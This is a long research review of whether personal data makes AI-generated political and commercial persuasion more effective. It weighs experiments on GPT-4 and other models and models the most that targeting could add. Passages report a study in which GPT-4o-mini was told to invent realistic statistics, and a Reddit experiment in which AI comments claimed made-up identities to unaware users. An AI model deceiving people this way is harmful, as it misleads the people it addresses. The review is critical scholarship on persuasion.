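Hackenburg and Margetts did this with 8,587 Americans, using GPT-4 as it stood in July 2023. Participants first reported ten facts about themselves: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. A random draw then put them in one of four groups:

- 10 percent read nothing and served as the control group.
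- 16 percent read a generic message of about 200 words, which GPT-4 wrote without seeing any of their data.
- 64 percent read a message that GPT-4 wrote after receiving one, three, five, seven or nine of their attributes.
- 10 percent read a message that GPT-4 had tailored to false attributes, so that it suited somebody else.

GPT-4 was told to use the attributes to choose its arguments and tone, but not to mention them. Each message argued for one of four stances, and participants then answered five questions about it. The table shows the effect of each kind of message in points, compared with the control group.

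| Issue | Generic | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| **Average, weighted by precision** | **6.20** | **4.83** | **3.12** |

On average, the tailored messages were 1.4 points less persuasive than the generic ones, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.226). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −3.6 to +0.9 points, so tailoring is unlikely to add more than about a point for this model and these issues. On sanctions and NATO, the tailored messages did significantly worse than the generic ones. Nearly everyone already supported renewable energy, which left little room for any message to increase support.

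More personal data didn't help either. Each extra attribute added 0.13 points, which was not significantly different from zero, and messages based on one attribute did about as well as those based on nine. No single attribute, including party, was more useful than the others. Tailored messages were more persuasive for people aged 46 or older than for younger people, which was the only subgroup difference.

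Hackenburg and Margetts offer three possible explanations. The best case for a policy may be the same for everybody. GPT-4 may be wrong about what particular groups believe. Or its training on human feedback may have taught it only the most common view in each group, so a message meant for a particular Democrat would be written for a stereotypical one.

The study's "best message" was a generic text that GPT-4 wrote anew for each reader. Nobody tested several generic texts and kept the strongest, which would probably have been harder to beat.

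Argyle and colleagues also found that a tailored message was no more persuasive than a generic one, using other issues and a different design. In May 2024 they ran two experiments, one about immigration with 1,862 Americans and one about politics in school classrooms with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view, and participants answered the same three questions before and after. The tailored messages drew on age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, location, party and ideology. All the approaches that worked moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the researchers estimate that they could have detected a difference of about 1.5 points between the tailored and generic messages.

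They also tested two kinds of six-turn conversation. In one, GPT-4 argued directly, and in the other it used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons to change. The researchers had expected motivational interviewing to work best, but it was usually the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect. Neither kind of conversation clearly beat the generic message, even though GPT-4 had the participant's background data in both.

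One reason tailoring added nothing may be that the tailored and generic messages made nearly the same arguments. When the researchers turned each text into a list of numbers that captures its meaning and plotted the results, tailored and generic messages formed separate clusters. But when GPT-4o summarized the main argument of each text in one sentence, the summaries overlapped almost completely. Argyle and colleagues welcome this, because it means that the groups differed in approach and not in the quality of their arguments. But it also means that GPT-4 changed how it presented the case to each reader much more than the case itself. If tailoring works mainly by choosing a different argument for each person, these messages were a weak test of it.

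### Matching messages to personality

Most of the studies that report gains used personality data, and most did not include a generic message. Simchon and colleagues ran four studies in the United Kingdom, one with 440 participants and three with about 800 each. Participants rated the persuasiveness of ten political ads from 1 to 5, then answered questions that measured their openness to experience. A language model had scored each ad by how much it should appeal to open people. The researchers standardized the participants' and ads' scores and tested whether ratings fell as the difference between them grew.

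Readers rated ads as slightly more persuasive when the ads matched their level of openness, a personality trait. For real Facebook ads, ratings fell by 0.07 in one study and 0.08 in another for each standard deviation of distance between the ad's openness and the reader's. They fell by 0.03 for ads that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit high or low openness, and by 0.01, just short of statistical significance, for ads rewritten by the older GPT-3. The researchers call the effects "rather small" but argue that they add up at scale. In their simulation, moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match pushed 2,490 of every 100,000 readers past the midpoint of the scale, so that they would call the ad more persuasive than not. The studies didn't measure whether anyone's opinion had changed.

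Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested a wider range of traits and topics in four studies (seven counting sub-studies), with 1,788 participants in total. In the first, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone ads that GPT-3 had written for opposite ends of a trait, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". People who were more extraverted, open or conscientious tended to prefer the ad written for that trait, but agreeableness made no difference. The later studies found similar patterns in sneaker ads and in speeches on climate action written to appeal to moral values such as loyalty or fairness, though the patterns were weaker or absent for some traits.

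Of the 33 effects Matz and colleagues tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were significant. But nearly all of them compare ads that suit the reader with ads that don't, and such a comparison can show a benefit even if personal data adds nothing. In the NATO results above, for example, the correctly tailored message scored 4.7 points higher than the wrongly tailored one, a highly significant difference, but 2.8 points lower than the generic one. Without the generic group, the experiment would have looked like strong evidence for tailoring, although it mostly measured the harm done by the wrong message. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether matching makes a message more persuasive or mismatching makes it less so.

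Only their last study, with 297 people, included generic ads. These participants had taken a personality test six to nine months earlier, so ChatGPT could write an ad for each person's most distinctive trait. Everyone rated a tailored and a generic ad for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers. Based on the ad each person saw first, the tailored Rome ad scored 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale than the generic one, and those who saw it said they would pay $117 more for the trip. The tailored sneaker ad did slightly better on both measures, but the differences weren't significant.

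The generic ads may have been a weak comparison. ChatGPT wrote them from the prompt "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome", which didn't ask it to be persuasive. The generic ad printed in the paper lists the usual sights and ends in three hashtags, while all three tailored examples are longer and more vivid. Part of the gain may therefore come from more detailed prompts that produced better ads for any reader.

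Telling people about the tailoring doesn't seem to weaken its effect. In one of the iPhone studies, Matz's team told some participants that an AI had written the ads, and told others that it had also tailored them to different personalities. Neither notice significantly changed the results. Simchon's team later tested warnings in a follow-up to their own studies, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. Matched ads were again more persuasive than mismatched ones, even with the warnings.

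### "When", not "if"

Teeny and Matz, who had both worked on the personality studies, responded to Hackenburg and Margetts in a letter to the same journal. They argued that researchers need to understand "when", not "if", generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion, and warned against treating the null result as conclusive. They said that GPT-4 hadn't personalized the messages enough, and that a null result was to be expected because the messages drew on ten "simple sociodemographics" rather than the "rich psychological characteristics" in their own research.

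Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accepted the first reason. In their own data, readers of tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say that the text would appeal most to somebody fairly similar to themselves, a weak sign that they had noticed the tailoring. They also agreed that AI might make personalization work in other experiments and pointed out that they had never claimed otherwise. They concluded that personalizing messages with current models doesn't guarantee a gain in persuasiveness, and that getting one may take richer data and more complex methods than many people had expected.

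They called the second reason "puzzling". Decades of political science have shown that party, race, age and gender strongly shape how people vote and respond to messages. Campaigns also already know these facts about voters but rarely know their personalities.

The contrast between simple and rich data is also weaker than the letter suggests. Matz's team gave ChatGPT one trait at a time, usually in a single short sentence. They had planned to use whole personality profiles but found that ChatGPT wrote a separate sentence for each trait. So neither side had tested a message that used detailed information about its reader. The question of "when" remained open, and the strongest evidence for either answer came from a few models released by early 2023.

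### Newer studies and the cost of getting it wrong

Two more recent papers add to this evidence, although neither used the newest models. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written ads with ads by human experts. In its first study, originally published in 2024, 400 participants saw ads tailored to high openness or high neuroticism. They preferred the AI's version 51.1 percent of the time, effectively a tie. A new study with 800 participants used general persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or to what most people do, and the AI's share rose to 59.1 percent. The researchers present this as progress from parity to superiority, but the new ads also included images, so the two results aren't comparable. Neither study shows whether tailoring helps, because both compared AI-written ads with human-written ones.

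Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested this directly in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans saw six short social media posts on one page, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. They could split a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. People wrote three of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. Each set had one generic post, one tailored to the reader and one tailored to the reader's opposite. The researchers sorted readers into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, so an older, religious, right-leaning man saw a mismatched post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. The generic posts came from the same instructions without the sentence about the audience, which makes them a fairer comparison than a bare request.

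In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, tailored posts received an average of 13.7 percent of the ten-cent bonus, compared with 11.1 percent for generic posts and 11.0 percent for wrongly tailored ones. The gain over generic posts is statistically significant but is only about a quarter of a cent. Because all six posts competed for the same bonus, the result doesn't show that tailoring increases total giving.

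It is also doubtful that the gain applies to AI. The figures combine human and AI posts. The human writers in the first experiment were students and graduates trained in behavioural science. For the second, Caffier and colleagues replaced them with ordinary Americans who wrote for people like themselves, and they suggest that this closer match explains why tailoring worked the second time. That explanation can't apply to the AI posts, which were the same in both experiments. Readers in the second experiment also rated the AI's tailored and generic posts as about equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7). The effect of tailoring on donations did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, so a gain for the AI posts remains possible, but the study doesn't establish one.

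The evidence that wrong tailoring does harm is more consistent. Readers in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's wrongly tailored posts at 4.55, well below its generic ones, and the first experiment showed the same pattern. Wrong tailoring made no significant difference to the ratings of human posts in either experiment, perhaps because the human writers relied less on the profile they were given. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, wrongly tailored messages had half the effect of generic ones, and those about NATO had almost none. But false data made no difference on digital privacy, and in the second donation experiment wrongly tailored posts raised about as much money as generic ones.

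Real data about people is often out of date or guessed, so some messages will be tailored to the wrong profile. Suppose correct tailoring made a message one point more persuasive than a generic one, which is more than Hackenburg and Margetts found, and wrong tailoring made it three points less persuasive, which is about what they found. Tailoring would then do more harm than good if more than a quarter of the profiles were wrong. The true threshold is probably higher, because most real profiles are only partly wrong. Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers who doubt their data to send the generic appeal.

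### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Participants | Personal data | Outcome | Tailored compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | Up to nine demographic and political attributes | Attitude | 1.4 points lower, not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | 1,862 and 1,819 | Demographic and political | Attitude change | No clear difference |
| Simchon and colleagues | 440 to 804 in each of four studies | Openness | Rated persuasiveness | Not tested |
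| Matz and colleagues, first three studies | 1,491 | One trait or moral value at a time | Ratings, willingness to pay | Not tested |
| Matz and colleagues, last study | 297 | One personality trait | Ratings, willingness to pay | Higher for a trip, no clear difference for sneakers |
| Meguellati and colleagues, first study | 400 | Openness or neuroticism | Choice between ads | Not tested |
| Caffier and colleagues, first study | 658 | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Donations | No gain |
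| Caffier and colleagues, second study | 642 | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Donations | 2.6 percent of the bonus higher, human and AI posts combined |

Much of the disagreement comes from studies that did not compare a personalized message with a generic one, and so did not test whether personal data makes a message more persuasive. The remaining studies still have conflicting results, but they differ in several ways at once, so no single cause can be isolated.

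Whether tailoring helps probably depends most on the quality of the generic message it is compared with. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to act as an expert in political persuasion and to choose its arguments strategically even when it had no personal data. Argyle's team gave it an expert role and a series of steps to follow. Tailoring added nothing in either study. It helped most in the Rome study, where the generic ad came from a simple request without such instructions.

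The result also depends on the outcome measured, since people can like an ad that suits them without changing their minds. When Matz's team showed 320 people one ad each, those who saw a matching ad rated it as more effective but weren't willing to pay significantly more. The opposite happened in the second experiment of the donation study, where tailored posts raised more money without getting better ratings. Rated persuasiveness is therefore weak evidence of a change in attitude or behaviour.

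The type of data explains less than Teeny and Matz suggested. The donation study found a gain using only demographic and political data, and personality data did not help sell sneakers. Nobody has yet given the same model both kinds of data about the same readers, which would test this directly.

The topic may matter more. A weekend in Rome can mean museums for one person and nightclubs for another, so a tailored ad can sell each of them a different trip. Matz and colleagues suggest that an experience offers more to personalize than a pair of shoes. A policy is the same for everybody, so only the reasons for supporting it can vary. If most people find the same reasons convincing, personal data would give a model little advantage. This would help explain why both of the large political experiments found no benefit from personal data, though neither tested a commercial product for comparison.

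Finally, the clearest gain comes from the smallest study. About 150 people saw each version first, so a difference had to be roughly 0.23 standard deviations or more to be statistically significant. The study would usually miss a true effect of 0.1, and when it did find a significant result, the estimate would be more than twice the true effect. The Rome ad's gain in ratings was 0.31 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.53, so the real gain could be large or close to zero.

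## Does personal data help an AI that converses?

A model can tailor a single message only to information it has beforehand. In a conversation, it can also respond to what the person says. Personal data could then matter less, because the person supplies much of it during the conversation, or more, because the model has several turns in which to use it.

The two best-known experiments on this question seem to disagree, in large part because they compare different things. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of agreement by 81.2 percent relative to human opponents, a figure that includes whatever advantage GPT-4 has without the data. The *Levers* experiments (Hackenburg and colleagues) found that personal data alone added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5.

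### Debating GPT-4 or another person

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans from Prolific take part in short online debates. Participants first stated their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Software then matched each of them with GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent could see those six facts, and the researchers instructed GPT-4 to use them to make its arguments more convincing.

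The 30 topics included whether students should wear school uniforms and whether the penny should stay in circulation. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5 and were then randomly assigned a side to argue. They had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, and then rated their agreement again. GPT-4 followed the same stages but wrote only one or two sentences in each, much less than its human opponents.

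The researchers measured agreement with the opponent's side. If a participant argued against uniforms, her opponent argued for them, so the researchers used her rating unchanged. If she argued for uniforms, the researchers reversed her rating by subtracting it from 6, which turns a 2 into a 4. Every group debated, so the study can rank the kinds of opponent but can't show how far any of them moved people compared with no debate.

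### What the 81.2 percent means

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Here the event is that a participant's final rating lies above some level:

odds = P(final rating above a) ÷ P(final rating at or below a), for a = 1, 2, 3 or 4

The statistical model assumes that an opponent multiplies these odds by the same factor at every level, and it adjusts for the participant's first rating. The factor for GPT-4 with personal data was 1.812, compared with human opponents who had no data. If 30 percent of people would end up above 3 after debating a human, the odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives 0.78, a probability of 44 percent. The 81 percent rise in the odds is therefore a rise of 14 percentage points in this example, and it would be smaller if the starting share were close to 0 or 100 percent.

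The study's summary reports that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than humans 64.4 percent of the time, excluding ties. This is the same result in another form, since 1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644, and an even match would give 50 percent. Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* misreported it as the AI being 64.4 percent more persuasive than people. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) also misstates the study's result, saying that models were about 80 percent more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographic data. That figure compares GPT-4 with the data to humans, not to GPT-4 without the data.

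### The comparison that isolates the data

The study included GPT-4 without personal data, which makes it possible to answer that question. The table shows the results after the journal's correction of 3 September 2026.

| Opponent | Compared with | Change in odds | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human with data | Human without data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without data | Human without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
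| GPT-4 with data | Human without data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 with data | GPT-4 without data | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% |

The last row compares GPT-4 with and without personal data. The original article reported a p-value of 0.04 and concluded that GPT-4 with the data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) attributes that p-value to a calculation error. With the correct reference group the p-value is 0.07, and the correction states that this comparison alone can't establish an advantage for personalization.

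The correction changes the conclusion more than the evidence. The estimate of 48.7 percent already followed from the published figures (1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.487), and a p-value of 0.04 from 150 debates per group would also have been weak support. GPT-4 with personal data beat GPT-4 without it about 60 percent of the time (interval 49 to 69 percent), where 50 percent is an even match. This leans towards a benefit but is also compatible with none.

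The second and third rows alone don't show that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. GPT-4 differed significantly from humans only when it had the data, but two similar estimates can fall on either side of the significance threshold, so the direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without data is needed.

The corrected article still includes the claim that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did. The data multiplied GPT-4's odds by 1.49 and the human debaters' odds by 0.84. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a ratio of 1.76 between these two changes, with an interval from about 1.0 to 3.1, so the evidence for this claim is borderline as well. The human debaters also had to read and use the data within the time limit for writing their arguments.

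### How large the gain might be in points

An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), reported the average change in ratings, which helps compare it with the *Levers* results. On a 1 to 5 scale, people who debated a human moved 0.22 steps away from their opponent, while those who debated GPT-4 with their personal data moved 0.14 steps towards it. More than half of the 0.36-step gap therefore comes from people hardening their views against human opponents. The researchers suspect that people partly persuaded themselves by arguing their assigned side first.

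A scale from 1 to 5 has four steps, so one step equals 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale and the gap of 0.36 steps equals 9 points. People who debated GPT-4 without data also moved away from their opponent on average. The data therefore made a raw difference of at least 0.14 steps, or 3.5 points, and at most 9 points if GPT-4 without data did at least as well as the human debaters.

Even 3.5 points would be eight times the 0.43-point gain in the *Levers* experiments. But individual changes varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 steps (30 points). With 150 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 7 points either way, so a true gain of half a point would fit the results quite well. Reliably detecting a gain as small as the one in *Levers* with ratings this noisy would have taken about 76,000 people in each group.

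It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the data. Salvi and colleagues measured features such as analytical language, emotional tone and readability, and found no difference between the texts GPT-4 wrote with and without the data. They suspect that the data instead changed which arguments GPT-4 chose. In Argyle and colleagues' written messages, by contrast, the data changed the presentation but left the main arguments almost the same.

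### Three ways of using the data

Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger test, with more than 91,000 persuasive conversations in total. They supplied personal data in three ways.

- **In the instructions.** In the first experiment, the model's instructions included the participant's starting rating and her written explanation of it.
- **In fine-tuning.** In the second experiment, about half of the successful conversations that the researchers used to fine-tune the two open models came with data on the participant. This covered her rating and explanation and nine more items: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in her opinion and how important she found the issue.
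- **In choosing replies.** In the second and third experiments, the reward model that chose among the draft replies could see all of these items in half of the conversations. It could then prefer one draft for a retired Conservative and a different one for a student who had never thought about the issue.

The researchers compared conversations with and without personal data separately for each combination of experiment, type of model and persuasion training.

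| Experiment | Models | Persuasion training | Gain from personal data | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, opening conversation | Chat-tuned | None | +0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
| First, opening conversation | Developer post-trained | None | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
| First, later conversation | GPT-4o | None | +0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| Second | Chat-tuned | None | +0.25 | −0.43 to 0.93 |
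| Second | Chat-tuned | Fine-tuning | +0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| Second | Chat-tuned | Reply selection | +0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| Second | Chat-tuned | Both | +0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| Second | Developer post-trained | None | −0.20 | −1.55 to 1.16 |
| Second | Developer post-trained | Reply selection | +0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| Third | Developer post-trained | None | +0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |
| Third | Developer post-trained | Reply selection | +0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

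Personal data increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, weighted by precision (0.22 to 0.64). This effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 5 percent of the 8.5 points that models achieved without the data. By the trend line for all models, personal data added slightly less than a doubling of training compute would. Instructing models to use facts and evidence added about five times as much as personal data.

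No method's estimated gain from personal data exceeded one point, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, but seven of the eleven intervals extend past one point. The largest gains came when the reward model had the data. The four estimates with reply selection average about 0.67 points (0.24 to 1.10), compared with 0.39 (0.14 to 0.64) for the models without persuasion training. This difference is well within chance, but reward models are still the place to look for a larger effect. A reward model is trained on measured changes in opinion, so it can learn how different people respond, whereas a model with personal data in its instructions has to guess.

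In their July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues stressed that personalization increased persuasion less than model scale, post-training and the information instruction did. The accepted manuscript keeps that ranking but adds that personalization makes AI more persuasive, and that even small effects can matter when a campaign reaches many people. The results support both points. A campaign that already collects personal data would gain something from using it, but it would do better to improve its instructions to the AI first.

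### What a conversation reveals without any data

The 0.43 points measure only the effect of supplying personal data from outside the conversation. Every model in the *Levers* experiments could already adapt to what the participant typed, so the figure doesn't include the whole value of tailoring.

The starting point for that comparison differs between experiments, so "personal data" means something different in each.

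| Study | What the model knew without personal data | What personal data added |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | The participant's arguments for an assigned side | Six demographic and political facts |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, first experiment | Everything the participant typed | Starting rating and written explanation |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, later experiments | Everything the participant typed | Starting rating, written explanation and nine further items |
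| Timm and colleagues | Everything the participant typed, her starting rating and a short statement of her opinion | Five demographic facts and five personality traits |

The first row may help explain why the estimate from the debates is larger. A participant who disliked uniforms might have had to defend them, so GPT-4 could learn little about her real views from her arguments. Her party and age could then provide some of the missing information. In the *Levers* conversations, people spoke for themselves and had usually given their main reasons within a few turns, so including those reasons in the model's instructions added little. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

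If conversation makes supplied data redundant, the data should help more in a written message, where the reader says nothing. Neither of the large political experiments with written messages found a gain, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Those experiments supplied demographic and political facts, not the reader's own reasons. A model given someone's reasons for an opinion can address them directly, but it would have to guess them if told only that she is 52 and votes Labour.

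The effect of adaptation itself is even less certain. It may account for some of the three points that conversation added over a written message, but the extra time and text may also have contributed. The two instructions that relied most on the listener, deep canvassing and moral reframing, did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. They also produced only about half as many factual claims, so the result may reflect the effect of using fewer facts more than the value of listening.

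A cleaner test would have the model write all its arguments for one group before the conversation starts, then deliver them in order whatever the participant says. A second group would get the same number of words from the same model, but with each reply written in response to the participant. The difference in persuasion between the groups would measure the value of adaptation. *Levers* could not estimate this because it had no group with fixed replies.

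### Personal data combined with invented statistics

Timm and colleagues looked for the upper limit of what a cheap model could do by combining several methods. They recruited 33 people through Prolific, and each went through six persuasion attempts on different topics, which took an hour and three quarters on average. The topics came mostly from Anthropic's 2024 study. In two of the attempts the participant read a short argument, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model. In the other four she debated GPT-4o-mini, which had one of these instructions:

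- argue against her position, with no further strategy;
- support the case with realistic-looking statistics, and invent them if none existed;
- tailor the argument to her age, gender, profession, education, the country where she had spent most time, and her scores on a ten-question personality test;
- combine the last two methods.

In the combined version, three copies of the model planned each reply in a private discussion. One suggested how to approach the participant, one produced statistics to match, and one wrote the reply. In a debate about moderating social media, the first copy noted that the participant was a teacher with a master's degree who would probably value diverse perspectives and worry about censorship. The third copy then told her that moderation lets all voices be heard, and cited a survey figure. The personal data shaped how the argument was framed, but the statistic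 was not specific to her.

The combined version had a 51 percent chance of moving participants towards its side, compared with 32 percent for the argument written by a person. This comparison doesn't show what personal data contributed, because the two conditions also differ in the writer, the format, the use of invented statistics and the planning step. The relevant comparison is between the debates with tailoring and those with no strategy, but with 33 attempts of each kind, a study would reliably detect only a difference of about 34 percentage points or more.

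The 19-point difference is uncertain. Treating the two sets of 33 attempts as separate groups gives an interval from about −4 to +42 points. The same people took part in both conditions, so the true interval may be somewhat narrower. The study does show how easy it is to set up such a system with a model that anyone can rent, which was part of its purpose.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to test outside a survey whether personal data makes AI more persuasive. In late 2024 and early 2025 they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion, invite others to argue against it and publicly credit replies that change their mind. For some of the comments, another model had first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The researchers did not tell the users or ask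 the moderators beforehand, and some comments claimed invented identities and experiences. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. After strong criticism, the researchers decided not to publish the study.

A draft summary had already circulated, which put the AI comments' success rate at three to six times that of human commenters, with personalized comments only slightly ahead of generic ones. These figures are weak evidence. They were never peer reviewed, and the human comparison was not randomized, because ordinary users chose which posts to answer. People who post on that forum have also asked to hear opposing views, and a public credit is a less precise measure of persuasion than ratings of opinion before and after. The invented identities may also have made the AI comments more persuasive, since a poster may give way to someone who claims first-hand experience. The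 researchers inferred the personal traits and could not check them with the posters, so the small gap between personalized and generic comments could mean that the data was useless or that much of it was wrong.

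## How much could targeting add at best?

Personal data added nothing measurable in the large political experiments on written messages, and less than half a point in the largest experiments on conversation. The models may have used the data badly, in which case better models could gain much more from it. Or perhaps the same message usually works best on everyone, which would leave little to gain.

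The calculation starts from effect heterogeneity, the extent to which the same message moves different people by different amounts. Let t(i, j) be the effect of message j on person i, in points. A campaign that sends everyone the same text does best with the text that has the highest average effect:

best single message = maximum over j of (average over i of t(i, j))

A campaign that knew every effect in advance could send each person the message that moves her most:

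perfect targeting = average over i of (maximum over j of t(i, j))

The difference between these two numbers is the most that targeting can add with a given set of messages. It is never negative, because a campaign can always send everyone the same text. The table uses invented numbers for three people and two arguments for a new rail line.

| Person | Case A: jobs | Case A: clean air | Case B: jobs | Case B: clean air |
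|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Carla | 10 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| **Average** | **6** | **4** | **6** | **4** |

In case A, the same message works best for all three people, so targeting adds nothing, even though the jobs argument moves Carla five times as far as Anna. In case B, Anna responds better to the argument about clean air. Sending it to her and the jobs argument to the others gives an average of 7 points, a gain of 1. A campaign might use the differences in case A to decide whom to contact, but writing different texts for different people helps only if they respond best to different messages.

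### Ten messages and an imperfect prediction

Nobody can observe t(i, j) directly, because the same person can't both read a message and not read it. A persuader has to predict it, so the gain from targeting depends on how accurate the predictions are.

Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign has ten messages with equal average effects. Each message's effect on a particular person differs from that average by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points, following a bell curve, and independently for each message. The highest of ten such draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so perfect prediction would add 2 × 1.54 = 3.1 points. If the campaign's predictions correlate with the true effects at only 0.3, the message it picks will on average be 0.3 times as far above the mean as the prediction suggests:

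gain = 2 × 0.3 × 1.54 ≈ 0.9 points

With a standard deviation of 5 points, the gain is 2.3 points at a correlation of 0.3 and 7.7 points with perfect prediction.

A small measured gain therefore has more than one possible explanation. The 0.43 points that personal data added in the *Levers* experiments would fit a correlation of 0.3 and person-specific effects with a standard deviation of 0.9, but also a correlation of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 2.8. Perfect prediction would add 1.4 points in the first case and 4.3 in the second. These numbers are only illustrative, because a conversation isn't a choice among ten fixed messages. But without knowing how much people differ, or how well the models predicted those differences, we can't tell from a small gain how much more targeting could add.

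### When some messages are better for everyone

Targeting can add the most when all messages have the same average effect. Usually some messages work better than others, so a campaign that has tested them can send a strong one to everybody, which leaves less for targeting to add.

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, measured how much real ads differ in persuasiveness, using 146 experiments in which mostly Democratic and left-leaning US campaigns had tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. The average ad shifted vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races below the presidential level, 1.2 points in the equivalent 2020 races, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The standard deviations of the ads' true effects were 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively, roughly half the average effect. Swayable, which ran the tests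 for the campaigns, employed several of the researchers and profits if people believe that testing ads is worthwhile. But the analysis covers the company's complete archive, so neither it nor its clients could leave out inconvenient results.

If the same ratio held for AI messages that move people by 6 points, their average effects would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. That is close to the 3.4 points by which messages varied in the single-message study. The formula for the gain from targeting then becomes:

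gain = 1.54 × (√(d² + (r × s)²) − d)

Here d is the standard deviation of the messages' average effects, s is the standard deviation of the person-specific effects, and r is the correlation between predictions and truth. The formula assumes the campaign knows each message's average effect from testing. The table compares d = 0, as in the example above, with d = 3.

| Person-specific standard deviation (s) | Correlation (r) | Gain if averages are equal | Gain if averages differ (d = 3) |
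|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 7.7 | 4.4 |

Under the same assumptions, finding the best of the ten messages and sending it to everyone adds 4.6 points over a message picked at random. Testing adds far more than targeting unless prediction is nearly perfect and differences between people are large. In *Levers*, too, a reward model that chose among an open model's draft replies added 2.3 points, several times what personal data added.

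Testing ads is also hard to replace with theory. Hewitt and colleagues coded the ads for features that scholars and campaign consultants expect to matter, such as a negative tone, new facts, emotional appeals and testimonials. None strongly predicted an ad's effect, and features associated with stronger effects in 2018 did not predict stronger effects in 2020. A model that could predict which text will work best on average would therefore be valuable even to a campaign with no personal data.

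### Targeting tested ads

The ideal test of targeting compares it with the single message that did best in earlier testing. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) did this with video ads for two policy campaigns, one about the US Citizenship Act of 2021 and one about universal basic income. According to MIT News, the study had two stages. In the first, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many ads or only read basic information about the policy. The researchers used their answers to train a machine learning model to predict which ad would work best on whom. In the second, more than 5,000 new participants saw the ad that had done best overall, an ad picked at random, an ad the model picked using one to four facts about them, or only the basic information.

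Targeting ads using one fact about each person, such as their party, was up to 70 percent more persuasive than showing everyone the best single ad, and using more facts added nothing. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign.

The 70 percent gain is relative to a small effect. If the best ad moved people by 2 points, the targeted ads would move them by 3.4. This is still a larger gain than the large studies of AI-written messages found, probably because the machine learning model was trained on thousands of people's measured responses, while GPT-4 wrote its messages without such data.

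The reason one fact did as well as four is less obvious. Perhaps party captures most of the differences that matter, or the data may have been too thin to show a benefit from the other three. If each campaign had 20 ads and the four facts were yes-or-no questions, there would be 16 kinds of people and 320 combinations of person and ad, with about 36 participants for each. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average for each combination is uncertain by about 3 points, which is more than most ads move anyone. A good statistical model can reduce this uncertainty by pooling information across combinations, but can't eliminate it. Each additional fact could improve predictions, but it also makes the estimates noisier.

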